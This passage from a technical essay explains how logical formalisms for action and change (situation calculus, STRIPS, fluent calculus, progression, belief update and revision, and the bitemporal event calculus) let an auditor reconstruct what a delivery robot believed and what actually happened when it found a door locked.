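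De Giacomo and Levesque also keep the robot from relying on a stale reading by attaching a guard to the successor state axiom, a condition that must hold before the robot can use the axiom. In their example, a robot can work out a door's state from having opened or closed it only if the robot is alone in the building. A security robot that closes a door and later finds it open can then infer that it is not alone. If the delivery robot's axiom for Locked had carried this guard, regression from step 4 could not have carried the reading at step 1 forward unless the robot had grounds to believe that nobody else was around. It would have returned no answer instead of a wrong one. The drawback is that the robot would have to look at the door more often.

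### Past situations inside the present one

Removing the outermost action from S4 leaves S3, removing the next leaves S2, and so on down to S0. Every earlier situation is a prefix of the current one, meaning an initial part of the same sequence. An agent that keeps the term for its current situation has therefore kept the terms for all its past situations too, and an auditor can ask about any of them by regression:

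| Situation | Last action | Door | Robot's room | Holding the parcel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | None | Unlocked | 1 | No |
| S1 | sense | Unlocked | 1 | No |
| S2 | pickup(parcel) | Unlocked | 1 | Yes |
| S3 | lock | Locked | 1 | Yes |
| S4 | go(2) | Locked | 1 | Yes |

The agent stores only the description of S0, the axioms and the sequence of actions, and anyone who has all three can compute the values in the table. Because ¬Locked(S1) and Locked(S4) concern different situations, the agent never has to delete either. Brachman and Levesque (2003) describe someone who believes that John was not a student at first, then enrolled and later graduated. This person's beliefs about John's history as a whole need not change when the world does.

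Some questions about the past take more than one regression. "Was the door locked at any point up to step 4?" quantifies over situations, so it is not regressable as it stands. But the auditor can ask about each of S4's five prefixes, counting S4 itself. The door is first locked in S3, so the answer is yes.

The tree of situations also contains histories that never happened. The robot's log describes one of them, do(go(2), S2), in which nobody touched the key and the robot reached room 2, so an auditor who asks what would have happened without the person already has the answer. Reiter counted such questions among the strengths of the calculus. But the basic calculus describes all branches alike, and Brachman and Levesque (2005) list among its limitations that it cannot express that an action has actually occurred. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots*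 (Hofmann, 2023) describes an extension that marks one path through the tree as actual. S0 is actual, a later situation can be actual only if the one before it was and the action was possible, and at most one action can actually follow each situation. These axioms only require that there be at most one actual path, so the log has to record which one it is.

### What the auditor has to trust

If the log holds the real sequence of actions, an auditor can replay it. Such a log may also be easy to produce. Reiter notes that running a program in GOLOG, a programming language whose basic instructions come from a basic action theory, yields a situation that represents the run. But replaying a log gives the right answers only if it contains every relevant action, the axioms are correct and the auditor knows enough about S0.

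Leaving an action out of a situation term amounts to claiming that it did not occur, since do(go(2), S2) is the history in which the robot set out immediately after picking up the parcel. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Situation Calculus*, avoids the problem by considering only a single agent in a fully observable world. Those assumptions fail in a building full of people with keys. Kelly and Pearce (2015) develop an account of knowledge in the calculus for several agents who each observe only part of what happens. It helps model what such an agent could have known, but it cannot supply missing log entries.

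Wrong axioms can mislead an auditor even when the log is complete, as the latch example showed. Hofmann illustrates successor state axioms with a robot that is always in the place it last went to, which is reasonable because his example has no doors. The same axiom, applied to the parcel robot's full history, would put that robot in room 2. Wrong axioms also don't usually cause a contradiction. Hofmann cites a result that a basic action theory, given a consistency condition on its axioms, is free of contradiction whenever its description of S0 and its naming axioms are. A theory can therefore be consistent but false of the building, and an auditor needs an observation, such as the robot's position after step 4, to show that something is wrong.

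Ignorance about S0 does less harm than the other two, because the auditor can see which facts are missing. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues regress a question about a switch through two flips and find that the switch is up afterwards if and only if it was up at the start, so an auditor who doesn't know the starting position at least learns to look for it. Regression can also stop before it reaches S0. *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains* (2012) relies on the fact that regression through a sequence of actions gives a formula that is correct for any situation in which the sequence begins, not just S0. If someone trustworthy inspected the building just after step 2, the auditor could regress At(2, S4) to S2 and check the result against the inspection, without trusting the earlier part of the log.

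### Numbering the steps instead

Many agents that reason in propositional logic, which has no variables, index fluents by whole numbers instead of by histories. Let Locked₃ mean that the door is locked after step 3, and Lock₃ that someone locks it at step 3. The successor state axiom for that step is:

Locked₃ ↔ Lock₃ ∨ (Locked₂ ∧ ¬Unlock₃)

The reasoning is the same as before, but without variables the agent needs a separate copy of each fluent's axiom for every step. With 1,000 fluents and 50 steps, that makes 50,000 copies, whereas the situation calculus uses 1,000 axioms for histories of any length.

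Numbering the steps separates the time of a fact from the actions that led to it. Unlike S3, the number 3 doesn't contain a history, so the agent has to record what happened at each step in separate sentences. With numbered steps, if the knowledge base contains neither Lock₃ nor ¬Lock₃, it does not entail that the door was still unlocked after step 3, and the auditor can see that the question is open. But if the engineer has the agent assume that any action it did not observe did not occur, the robot will hold ¬Lock₃ and make the same mistake as before.

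In the 1997 debate, Soutchanski argued that languages with a single time line have no term that records which actions came before a failure. Erik Sandewall, who worked with such languages, answered that a time line already contains those actions, and asked why it should matter that they don't form a term. Sandewall seems to be right for an auditor reconstructing a single run, because a numbered list of actions holds the same information as S4. The difference matters when the auditor wants to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A single theory in the situation calculus can entail both that the robot is in room 1 in do(go(2), S3) and that it is in room 2 in do(go(2), S2). On a single time line, At₄ for room 2 has only one truth value, so the auditor has to make a second copy of the record with the locking removed.

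Information that arrives late is easier to handle with numbered steps than with situation terms. When the person tells the robot at step 6 about the key, a robot that has left step 3 open can add Lock₃, and Locked₃ and Locked₄ follow. In the situation calculus, a newly discovered action changes the term for every later situation. The situation the robot recorded as do(go(2), S2) was actually do(go(2), do(lock, S2)), and any reading recorded under the old term now belongs under the new one. An auditor should keep the old term as well, because regression over it, with the reading from step 1, still gives what the robot expected when it set out.

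## Updating the knowledge base after each action

An agent can store facts with no situation argument and overwrite them as the world changes, instead of indexing each fact by a history. *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression* points out that such an agent updates its knowledge base once per action, whereas an agent using regression must work back through its history for every question. Ponomaryov and Soutchanski (2017), in *Progression of Decomposed Local-Effect Action Theories*, consider updating the only feasible method for agents that run indefinitely.

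### Adding and deleting facts

*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) introduced the best-known method of this kind, in a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Each action has a precondition, a delete list and an add list. According to *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus* (1985), the program checks that the precondition holds, deletes the sentences on the delete list from its database and adds those on the add list.

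Fikes and Nilsson allowed any first-order formula in the database. Brachman and Levesque present a simpler version, in which the database is a list of atomic facts such as In(robot, room1) and describes one state of the world at a time. If the agent has complete knowledge, any fact missing from the list is false. Suppose the delivery robot knows everything at the start, sees the person lock the door, and then sees the person unlock it again:

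| Event | Delete | Add | Database afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | At(1) |
| The robot picks up the parcel | Nothing | Holding(parcel) | At(1), Holding(parcel) |
| The person locks the door | Nothing | Locked | At(1), Holding(parcel), Locked |
| The person unlocks the door | Locked | Nothing | At(1), Holding(parcel) |
| The robot goes to room 2 | At(1) | At(2) | At(2), Holding(parcel) |

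No event after the second row has Holding(parcel) on its delete list, so the fact is still in the database when the robot reaches room 2. Under this "sleeping dog" strategy, the program needs neither a frame axiom to keep the fact nor a proof that it persisted. But the database is the same after the unlocking as it was before the locking, so an auditor who has only the later database cannot tell that anyone touched the lock.

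In the table, the robot attempts the trip only when the door is unlocked. To represent a failed attempt, an engineer can give the action a conditional effect: if the door is unlocked, At(2) replaces At(1), and otherwise nothing changes. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues warn that such a rule is not an ordinary implication, because its condition concerns the state before the action and its effect the state after. An ordinary implication "if A, then B" also means "if not B, then not A". If the rule in the Yale shooting problem that shooting with a loaded gun leaves the person dead were an ordinary implication, it would also wrongly mean that shooting at a living person leaves the gun unloaded.

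Indirect effects need separate treatment. If the robot's database also listed the parcel's room, the trip to room 2 would make that entry out of date, like the location of the spoon in the cup. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe a remedy that divides fluents into basic ones, which actions change directly, and derived ones, which the program recalculates after each action. The robot's room and what it is holding would be basic. The program would derive the parcel's room from the rule that a parcel the robot is holding is in the same room as the robot.

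When an agent has complete knowledge, its knowledge base is essentially an ordinary relational database, and its actions are operations on that database. In *Exploiting a Relational DBMS for Reasoning about Actions*, De Giacomo and Palatta used this correspondence to build a reasoning system on standard database software.

### State update axioms

A delete list is an instruction to a program rather than a sentence, so nothing follows from it by logic alone. *How to Progress a Database II* notes that researchers had proposed many logical interpretations of STRIPS without making clear what its lists mean, especially when the agent's knowledge is incomplete. Thielscher's fluent calculus expresses the same kind of updating in sentences of first-order logic. *The Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 2000) applies it to a delivery robot that initially knows whether two of the doors in its building are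 closed and nothing about the others.

The calculus treats fluents as objects that a sentence can refer to. State(*s*) stands for the collection of all fluents that are true in situation *s*, and the symbol ∘ joins collections together. Suppose the parcel robot knows after step 1 that it is in room 1, that the door is unlocked and that it is not holding the parcel. It can write:

State(S1) = At(1) ∘ *z*

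Here *z* stands for everything else that is true, whether or not the robot knows about it. A further condition excludes Locked and Holding(parcel) from *z*. The state update axiom for picking things up is:

¬Holds(Holding(*x*), *s*) → State(do(pickup(*x*), *s*)) = State(*s*) ∘ Holding(*x*)

If the robot is not already holding *x*, the new state is the old one with Holding(*x*) joined on. Replacing State(S1) with the collection above gives:

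State(S2) = At(1) ∘ Holding(parcel) ∘ *z*

This single substitution carries over At(1) and everything in *z*, including facts the robot has no information about. An axiom that removes a fact reverses the equation. When someone unlocks a locked door, State(do(unlock, *s*)) ∘ Locked = State(*s*), so joining Locked to the new state gives the old one. In the 1999 version of the calculus, this works only because no state may contain the same fluent twice. Without that restriction, the new state could still contain Locked and satisfy the equation.

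Thielscher claims on this basis to have solved the inferential frame problem as well as the representational one. In the earlier example of 50 actions and 1,000 fluents, the agent would make 50 substitutions, checking each time which axiom applies, instead of up to 50,000 steps of reasoning. An older method could also compute a whole new state in one step, but it needed a complete list of the facts that were true at the start. Thielscher's method doesn't need this list because *z* can stand for whatever the agent doesn't know. He also proves that state update axioms are essentially equivalent to successor state axioms as long as no action can affect an unlimited number of objects.

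That exception matters for an action such as exploding a bomb, which destroys everything nearby. A state update axiom can define the set of destroyed objects but cannot list them, so Thielscher concedes that the inferential problem returns whenever such an action occurs. The number of axioms can also grow quickly. Each combination of conditional effects may need its own axiom, so an action with ten conditional effects could need 1,024 axioms. Thielscher considers this acceptable because most actions have few effects. If the agent doesn't know whether a condition holds, its description of the new state splits into cases. For example, after the nephew mixes the milk into the tea, the description includes one case where the milk was poisoned and one where it wasn't.

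The equations can also be used to infer earlier states from later ones. In Thielscher's murder story, the witness reports that the aunt died after drinking the tea, and the axioms then entail that the milk was poisoned from the start. An auditor could reason in the same way from the outcome of a robot's trip. The fluent calculus still treats situations as histories, so State(S1) and State(S2) are separate terms and the logic itself deletes nothing. Information about earlier states is lost only if a program keeps the latest state and discards the earlier ones.

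LPS, a logic-based programming language by Robert Kowalski and Fariba Sadri, keeps only the current state as a program runs. The facts in this state have no time stamps, and the program overwrites them as events occur. Kowalski and Sadri define the program's meaning by a model that contains every state and event of the run, with time stamps. When the person locks the door, the program adds "locked" to its current facts and leaves "holding the parcel" unchanged. In the model, the robot is holding the parcel at time 2 and again at time 3. The frame axiom, that a fact persists unless an event ends it, is therefore true of the model, although the program never used it in its computation. An auditor may use the frame axiom to reason about an LPS run, but needs a saved record of the run's events because the current state no longer contains them.

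### Forgetting before adding

STRIPS in its basic form can't represent sensing or actions with uncertain outcomes. Deleting facts from a list also goes wrong when the agent's knowledge is incomplete. Suppose the robot pushes a storeroom door and it doesn't open. The robot concludes that the door is locked or jammed:

Locked ∨ Jammed

The person with the key unlocks the door. A STRIPS-style program would look for the sentence Locked to delete, but the knowledge base contains Locked ∨ Jammed, not Locked itself. If the program just adds ¬Locked, the knowledge base now entails Jammed, and the robot sends for a carpenter. But the door may only have been locked, in which case it now opens. The error comes from combining a sentence about the door before the key turned with one about the door afterwards.

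The agent should first forget the old value of Locked. Forgetting a fact means weakening the knowledge base just enough that it no longer says anything about that fact, while keeping all its consequences about everything else. Lin and Reiter proved in 1994 that for a sentence φ and a single fact *p* this amounts to:

forget(φ, *p*) = (φ with *p* true) ∨ (φ with *p* false)

For the storeroom door, the calculation is short:

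1. With Locked true, "locked or jammed" is true whatever the state of the door otherwise, so it carries no information.
2. With Locked false, it becomes Jammed.
3. Joining the two results with "or" gives a sentence that is always true, so nothing remains of the original disjunction.

The agent then adds ¬Locked. Its knowledge base entails that the door is not locked and leaves open whether it is jammed, which is correct.

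Deleting every sentence that mentions the lock would give the same result here, but it can lose useful information. Suppose the robot knows Locked ∨ Jammed and also knows that the door is locked only if the night guard has done his round, or Locked → Round. Together, these two sentences reduce to Round if Locked is true and to Jammed if Locked is false, so forgetting Locked leaves Round ∨ Jammed. If the robot later learns that the guard has not done his round, it can conclude that the door is jammed, which it could not do if it had deleted both sentences.

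Forgetting can also make a knowledge base harder to divide into separate parts. The robot began with one sentence connecting the lock to the jam and another connecting the lock to the guard's round. It ends with a single sentence connecting the jam directly to the round, so it can no longer keep those two subjects in separate parts. Ponomaryov and Soutchanski show that a knowledge base that divides into parts can stop doing so after a single action.

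### Update and revision

Someone had unlocked the storeroom door, so the robot was wrong to conclude that it was jammed. If the person had instead said, "That door was never locked," the same conclusion would have been right. In both cases, the robot learns that the door is not locked, but only the unlocking changes the world. Belief update handles such changes, while belief revision handles new information about an unchanged world. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues credit Katsuno and Mendelzon (1991) with clarifying the distinction.

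| What the robot thought possible | After someone unlocks the door | After learning that it was never locked |
|---|---|---|
| Locked and not jammed | Unlocked and not jammed | Ruled out |
| Locked and jammed | Unlocked and jammed | Ruled out |
| Unlocked and jammed | Unlocked and jammed | Unlocked and jammed |
| What the robot should conclude | The door may or may not be jammed | The door is jammed |

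Katsuno and Mendelzon's update operators take each possible state separately and move it to the closest state in which the new information is true. The robot then has to allow for every resulting state. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson gave the standard account of revision, a set of conditions for rational revision known as the AGM postulates. If the new information is consistent with the agent's beliefs, AGM revision simply adds it, which is why revision only rules out states in the right-hand column. If it conflicts with them, the agent gives up some old beliefs, typically the ones it finds least plausible.

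Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates have drawn criticism. One requires that updating with something the agent already believes changes nothing. Suppose the robot knows that a parcel is in room 1, and a colleague then picks it up and puts it down in room 1 or room 2. The robot already believes that the parcel is in one of those rooms, so under this postulate it would still believe that the parcel is in room 1. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues report a proof by Herzig and Rifi that no operator satisfying the postulates handles such disjunctions correctly. An agent that first forgets where the parcel was and then adds "room 1 or room 2" correctly concludes that it could be in either room, though such methods sometimes forget more than they should.

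Another postulate guarantees a consistent result whenever the knowledge base and the report are each consistent. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues object that some changes are impossible, such as a dead person coming back to life, and that an update that requires one should fail. For an auditor, a failed update would be a useful warning that a sensor or an earlier belief was wrong.

At step 5 of the original story, the robot believes the door to room 2 is unlocked but senses that it is locked. If it treats the reading as an update, it assumes someone has locked the door since it last looked. If it treats the reading as a revision, it assumes the door was already locked and its belief was wrong. Both operations replace "unlocked" with "locked" and produce the same knowledge base. An auditor can find out which assumption the robot made only if the robot recorded the operation as well as the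 result.

Some agents need both revision and update. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues illustrate Boutilier's generalized update with someone who goes to bed believing that the lawn is dry and finds it wet in the morning. She revises her belief about the lawn, infers that it rained, and then updates her other beliefs to include the effects of rain, such as a wet road. Similarly, the robot could revise its belief about the door, infer that someone had turned the key, and then update its beliefs about anything else that depends on the lock.

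At step 6, the person reports that the door was locked at step 3. This is harder to add to the knowledge base, which describes only the present and already contains "the door is locked". Unless the robot can store a sentence about an earlier time, it has to discard the most useful part of the report, the reference to step 3.

### Progression

Forgetting the old values and adding the new ones is an instance of a general operation that Lin and Reiter called progression and defined precisely in 1997. A progression of a basic action theory through an action is a set of sentences about the situation after the action. Its models are exactly those that match some model of the original theory on everything that never changes and on the value of every fluent in the new situation. A progression therefore entails exactly what the original theory entails about the new situation.

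An equivalent definition in *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression* shows how to build one. The new knowledge base is a sentence of this form:

After each action, the updated knowledge base is the statement that the fluents had some set of old values that made the old knowledge base true and that lead to the present values under the successor state axioms.

For the storeroom door, the sentence means that some old value of Locked made "locked or jammed" true, and that the door is now unlocked. The first part is true whether or not the door is jammed, because the old value could have been "locked", so only ¬Locked remains, as before.

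When a fluent is a single yes-or-no fact, a program can handle the words "there are" by trying both values. When a fluent applies to an unlimited number of objects, its old values form a relation, so the sentence means that some relation exists. Expressing this takes second-order logic, because first-order logic can express the existence of objects but not of relations. Second-order logic is much harder to reason with, and no program can find all of its consequences.

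Suppose the rooms of a building have alarms, and a robot knows that of any two rooms joined by a door, exactly one has its alarm on. Someone then presses a button that silences every alarm. The robot now knows that all the alarms are off, but it can still conclude from its old knowledge that the rooms can be divided into two groups so that every door leads from one group to the other. This means that no odd number of rooms can be joined in a ring. No finite set of first-order sentences about the doors captures all of this, though an infinite set can, with one sentence for each odd number. But Vassos and Levesque proved that for some theories, no set of first-order sentences, even an infinite one, preserves every conclusion about the future.

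Researchers have therefore looked for restrictions under which first-order logic is enough. *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression* analyses three classes of theory:

| Class | What an action may change | What the knowledge base must look like | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local-effect | Only facts about objects that the action names | No special form | Unlocking a door changes only that door |
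| Normal | Also facts about other objects, if the conditions for these wider changes involve no fluent that the action itself changes widely | Sentences about a widely changed fluent *F* have the form "if *F*, then …" or "if …, then *F*" | The robot changes rooms with everything it is holding |
| Acyclic | Also wider changes that depend on one another, if the dependencies never form a circle and the conditions have a suitable form | As for normal theories, but each sentence mentions at most one widely changed fluent | A power cut turns off every lamp and blinds the camera in every room where the lamp was on |

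A local-effect action can change only a limited number of individual facts, so a program can forget them one at a time with the true-or-false rule. In a normal theory, the program forgets a widely changed fluent by combining the sentences that imply it with the sentences it implies. Suppose the robot knows that every parcel for the morning round is in room 1, and that everything in room 1 is insured. When it forgets where the parcels were, it keeps the conclusion that every parcel for the morning round is insured. The sentence about the alarms does not have the required form, because it relates the alarm in one room to the alarm in another.

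The power cut falls outside the normal class because its effect on a camera depends on a lamp that it also turns off. The program can still forget the old values if it handles the cameras before the lamps. If the effect on the lamps also depended on the cameras, no such order would exist. The acyclic class does not contain every normal theory, however. A normal theory may include "every room with a working camera has its lamp on" even when an action changes both fluents throughout the building, but an acyclic theory may not.

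In all three classes, the knowledge base grows at most polynomially with a single action. An agent must also be able to answer questions after the update, but no program can decide every question of what follows in general first-order logic. The same analysis shows that if an agent's theory belongs to one of two simpler fragments of logic, in which a program can always decide what follows, the updated knowledge base stays in that fragment.

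### What progression discards

A progressed knowledge base gives the same answers as the original theory about the new situation and everything that could happen after it. If an auditor asks whether the robot would reach room 2 if someone unlocked the door now, the latest knowledge base gives the same answer as the history. But Lin and Reiter's definition does not require a progression to preserve any answer about earlier situations, and different pasts often lead to the same knowledge base. For example, one robot may believe that the storeroom door is locked or jammed, while another has no belief about the door. After both see someone unlock it, each believes only that the door is not locked.

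Even with a list of the actions, an auditor could not recover the agent's earlier beliefs by working backwards from the current knowledge base. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues call this kind of reasoning postdiction. For each action, it finds all the earlier states that could have led to a state the agent now considers possible. In their example, an agent has gone outside, and afterwards it is raining and the agent is dry. It follows by postdiction that the agent had an umbrella, even if the agent previously had no belief about one. The delivery robot ended up in room 1 after trying to go to room 2, so it follows that the door was locked when the robot set out. The door was locked at step 4, but the robot believed then that it was unlocked.

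The auditor should recover the belief by starting from the robot's initial knowledge base and repeating its updates in order. The initial knowledge base contains At(1) and nothing about the door. The sensor reading at step 1 adds ¬Locked, and picking up the parcel at step 2 adds Holding(parcel) without affecting the lock. When the robot sets out at step 4, its knowledge base still contains ¬Locked. The auditor should not add the door's locking to the updates, because the robot did not know about it.

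This method works only if the log includes every action, message and sensor reading that changed the knowledge base. For each one, the log should also show whether the agent performed an update or a revision. The auditor needs the axioms that were in force at the time and the procedure the agent used to apply them. In a revision, an agent that has to give up one of several beliefs may have more than one reasonable choice. If the procedure doesn't always lead to the same choice, the log has to record which belief the agent gave up.

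An agent can also let the auditor undo each change, starting from the current knowledge base, by recording the sentences it actually added and removed, including any that it weakened by forgetting. The add and delete lists are not enough. For example, if someone turns the key in a door that is already locked, Locked is on the add list but the database does not change. An auditor who undid the action by removing Locked would wrongly conclude that the door had been unlocked before the action.

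Storing a copy of the whole knowledge base after each step avoids having to repeat or undo anything, though most systems would save space by storing occasional checkpoints and the changes between them. The auditor can open the copy from just before step 4 and check whether it entails that the door is unlocked. But separate copies don't record how facts at one time depend on facts at another. If the robot never senses the door, for example, its copies from before and after it picks up the parcel contain nothing about the lock. The full theory entails that the door was locked afterwards if and only if it was locked before, but neither copy does, because each describes a single situation. If a witness later establishes that the door was locked at the start, an auditor can carry that fact forward using the action log and the axioms, but not from the copies alone.

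The agent must also keep its old copies unchanged. If it went back after the person's report at step 6 and marked the door as locked in the copies from steps 3 and 4, those copies would describe the building correctly, but they would no longer contain the belief that led the robot to go to the door.

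## Dated events and corrected records

An agent that keeps only its present knowledge base cannot store the person's report at step 6, because the report is about step 3. An agent that uses the event calculus stores dated events and works out from them what was true at any time. Kowalski and Sergot (1986), in *A Logic-based Calculus of Events*, developed the calculus for updating databases and understanding stories, where information often arrives in a different order from the events it describes.

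The main example in "A Logic-based Calculus of Events" has four sentences. Mary was hired as a lecturer in May 1970, John left as a lecturer in June 1975, Mary left as a professor in October 1980, and Mary was promoted from lecturer to professor in June 1975. From the first three sentences, a program can conclude that Mary became a lecturer in 1970 and stopped being a professor in 1980, but not when her rank changed. The fourth sentence gives that date, so the program concludes that she was a professor in February 1978. If someone then adds records that she left in January 1978 and was rehired in October 1979, the program withdraws that conclusion without deleting any of the four sentences.

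### Deriving the state of the door

The calculus needs four predicates:

- Happens(*e*, *t*): event *e* happens at time *t*.
- Initiates(*e*, *f*): event *e* makes fluent *f* true.
- Terminates(*e*, *f*): event *e* makes fluent *f* false.
- HoldsAt(*f*, *t*): fluent *f* is true at time *t*.

Kowalski (1992), in *Database Updates in the Event Calculus*, gives a simplified version in which facts persist only forwards in time. With small changes of notation, its central rule is:

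HoldsAt(*f*, *t*) if Happens(*e*, *t*₁) ∧ Initiates(*e*, *f*) ∧ *t*₁ < *t* ∧ not ∃*e′*, *t*₂ (Happens(*e′*, *t*₂) ∧ Terminates(*e′*, *f*) ∧ *t*₁ < *t*₂ ≤ *t*)

A fluent is true if an earlier event started it and no event since then has ended it. The program checks the second condition using negation as failure, which means that it treats a statement as false if it fails to prove it. It searches the recorded events for one that ended the fluent and, if it finds none, concludes that the fluent persisted.

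For the door, the engineer writes that locking initiates Locked and terminates Unlocked, and that unlocking does the reverse. Because Locked and Unlocked are separate fluents, a robot with no information about the door derives neither. Sensing doesn't change the door, but the first reading has to enter the record. The engineer can record it as an event that initiates Unlocked at step 1, much as Kowalski uses an artificial first event to introduce the facts that hold at the start.

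After step 6, the record includes the locking at step 3, and "locked at step 4" follows:

1. Happens(lock, 3) is in the record.
2. Locking initiates Locked.
3. Step 3 is earlier than step 4.
4. The only recorded event after step 3 and up to step 4 is the robot's attempt to go to room 2, which does not terminate Locked.

So HoldsAt(Locked, 4) is true. HoldsAt(Unlocked, 4) fails, because the locking ended what the first reading had started.

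The engineer doesn't have to write that picking up a parcel leaves the lock unchanged, because the pickup affects the lock only if a rule gives it that effect. Kowalski notes that negation as failure avoids the Yale shooting problem for the same reason. He also suggests limiting how long a fluent persists to a period that is reasonable for that fluent.

### One time line

The situation calculus describes a tree of possible histories, but the event calculus describes a single time line, so Happens(lock, 3) means that the locking actually occurred at time 3. To find out what would have happened without the person, an auditor has to copy the record and remove the locking from the copy, as with numbered steps.

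In Kowalski and Sergot's event calculus, events need not form a complete sequence. They treat John's departure and Mary's promotion as events on the same day. They can also record that John went to the theatre after he came home from work, without dating either event. A situation term, by contrast, puts every action in a definite order. Kowalski adds that predicates such as "Planned" can stand beside Happens, which would let the robot record an intended trip without asserting that it took place.

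### The case against overwriting

Kowalski contrasts this approach with ordinary databases, which add and delete facts much as STRIPS does. He grants that they are efficient but finds four faults in them.

An agent that deletes "Bob has the book" and adds "John has the book" may be recording a gift (an update) or correcting a mistake (a revision). Overwriting also destroys information about the past. Most databases keep a log that can restore an earlier state, but a query can then reach only one state at a time. To find out whether the door was ever locked while the robot held the parcel, an auditor would have to restore the states one after another.

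The database also relies on updates arriving in the order the events occurred, and it accepts updates that correspond to no event. A program could delete "John has book 1" and add "Mary has book 4", although no single act of giving would do both.

Storing a start time and an end time with each fact fixes the first three faults but not the fourth, because the database still has no rule connecting facts with the events that change them. In the event calculus, a program enters only the event "Bob gives the book to John", and the rules imply that Bob's possession ends and John's begins at the same time.

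### A report that arrives late

Before the person speaks at step 6, the robot's record has a reading that initiates Unlocked at step 1, a reading that initiates Locked at step 5, and no event that terminates Unlocked. The simple rule would therefore imply that the door is both locked and unlocked. Kowalski describes the same problem with a book. Bob gives it to John, and Mary later gives it to Bob. Since the record contains no event in which John parts with the book, John and Bob both appear to have it.

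He discusses three remedies. The database can reject an event whose background is missing, but this would exclude Mary's gift, which really happened. It can treat the start of one relationship as the end of any incompatible one, so that John keeps the book until Mary gives it to Bob. Or, as in the 1986 version, it can infer that an unreported event ended John's possession sometime before Mary's gift.

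The choice between the last two affects an audit. If the reading at step 5 ends Unlocked, the robot's record implies that the door was unlocked at step 4, which is false. If the program instead infers an unreported event between steps 1 and 5, it cannot derive whether the door was unlocked at step 4. This is correct, because neither reading shows when the key turned.

At step 6 the robot adds Happens(lock, 3), and HoldsAt(Locked, 4) now follows. Suppose that, under the rule for going to room 2, the robot arrives only if the door is unlocked. The earlier record implied that the door was unlocked at step 4, and therefore that the robot reached room 2. The record now implies that the robot stayed in room 1, although nobody has edited any sentence about rooms.

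New information about the order of events can also overturn conclusions, as Cervesato, Montanari and Provetti (1993) point out. Suppose the record contains a locking and an unlocking, both before step 4, but not their order. Under the simple rule, the program cannot show that the unlocking followed the locking, so it concludes that the door was locked at step 4. It cannot show the opposite order either, so it also concludes that the door was unlocked. Once someone adds the order to the record, the program drops one of the two conclusions.

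These changes make the record a better guide to what was true at step 4, but a worse guide to what the robot believed at that step. After step 6, the record implies that the door was locked at step 4, and the conclusion the robot acted on no longer follows from it. The robot has kept every event it recorded, but not the step at which it recorded each one.

### Valid time and record time

The remedy is to store two times with each event. Valid time is when something was true or happened in the world. Record time, which database researchers usually call transaction time, is when the system recorded it. Sripada, in *A logical framework for temporal deductive databases*, extends the event calculus to handle both. For the door, the robot's record after step 6 would be:

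| Event | Valid time | Record time |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor shows that the door is unlocked | 1 | 1 |
| The person locks the door | 3 | 6 |
| The sensor shows that the door is locked | 5 | 5 |

To answer the question *Was the door locked at step 4?*, the auditor uses all three rows. The answer is yes, because the locking at step 3 initiated Locked and no event had ended it by step 4.

*According to the record as it stood at step 4, was the door locked?* The auditor uses only the rows with a record time of 4 or earlier, which leaves the first reading. That reading initiated Unlocked, and no remaining row ended it, so the answer is no.

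Both answers come from the same rules, applied to different sets of events. Sripada handles such queries the same way, first selecting the events that the database accepted at the chosen record time and then reasoning only from those. In one of his examples, a university promotes Mary from lecturer to professor with effect from 1 October 1987 but doesn't enter the promotion until 15 November. Her rank on 2 October is therefore lecturer according to the database of 14 November, but professor according to the database after 15 November.

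The two times differ in how much an auditor can infer from a missing entry. A database contains every transaction it has made, in order, but it may lack many events that happened in the world. If the rows recorded by step 4 show no locking of the door, that is only weak evidence that nobody had locked it. It is conclusive evidence that the database contained no record of a locking at that step, provided that nobody has tampered with the record since.

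The person's report fills a gap and contradicts no recorded event. A report can also be wrong, and Sripada handles this by adding a new event and stating that it revises the old one. In his example, a clerk records on 3 January that John became a lecturer on 1 January, and on 8 January corrects the date to 5 January. John was a lecturer on 2 January according to the database of 6 January, but not according to that of 9 January. The mistaken entry stays in the database, but the program stops using it on 8 January.

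A database can contain an entry that its rules never accepted. If the correction reaches the database on 8 January and the mistaken report arrives on 10 January, Sripada's rules never accept the report. An auditor who looked only at the report's record time would wrongly conclude that the database had relied on it from 10 January.

### What one time cannot separate

In one variation on the original story, the person locks the door at step 5, after the robot's attempt and just before the second reading. In another, the robot watches the person lock the door at step 3 and records it immediately. The table shows what a store with only one kind of time would contain.

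| What happened | Valid time only | Record time only |
|---|---|---|
| Locked at step 3, discovered later | Unlocked from 1, locked from 3 | Unlocked from 1, locked from 5 |
| Locked at step 5, after the attempt | Unlocked from 1, locked from 5 | Unlocked from 1, locked from 5 |
| Locked at step 3, seen by the robot | Unlocked from 1, locked from 3 | Unlocked from 1, locked from 3 |

If the store keeps only record time, the first two stories look the same, so the auditor cannot tell whether the robot was wrong when it set out. Banu described this confusion between a correction and a change in the world. Sripada notes that such a store cannot accept information that applies to an earlier time or correct an error in a past state, so the report at step 6 would not help.

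With valid time only, the first and third stories look the same, and the auditor cannot tell whether the robot knew about the lock. Corrections also leave no record of what they replaced. In Kowalski's example, a data store lists Bob as the owner of a book since September 1971. If it turns out that John had the book all along, the program deletes Bob's entry and gives John one with the same starting date.

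The distinction also has legal uses. Sripada mentions that under the British Nationality Act a person can become a citizen with effect from birth. An official who treated that person as a foreigner ten years earlier may have been right on the information then available. Only a store that records both times can show this.

### Rebuilding an agent's past beliefs

Banu applies the same idea to agents built from language models. Each fact in the memory has a valid interval, a record interval, a source and, if it corrects an earlier fact, a pointer to that fact. To correct a fact, the program ends the old entry's record interval and adds a new entry. A query takes two times and returns the facts whose valid interval contains the first and whose record interval contains the second. For the robot, even after step 6, a query with both times set to 4 would return "the door is unlocked".

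In one of Banu's demonstrations, an agent works through a business task in four stages, and the last stage corrects an assumption made in the first. The memory keeps the earlier facts with their original record times, so an auditor can check what it contained when any stage ran. Banu claims that this makes past belief states "exactly reconstructible."

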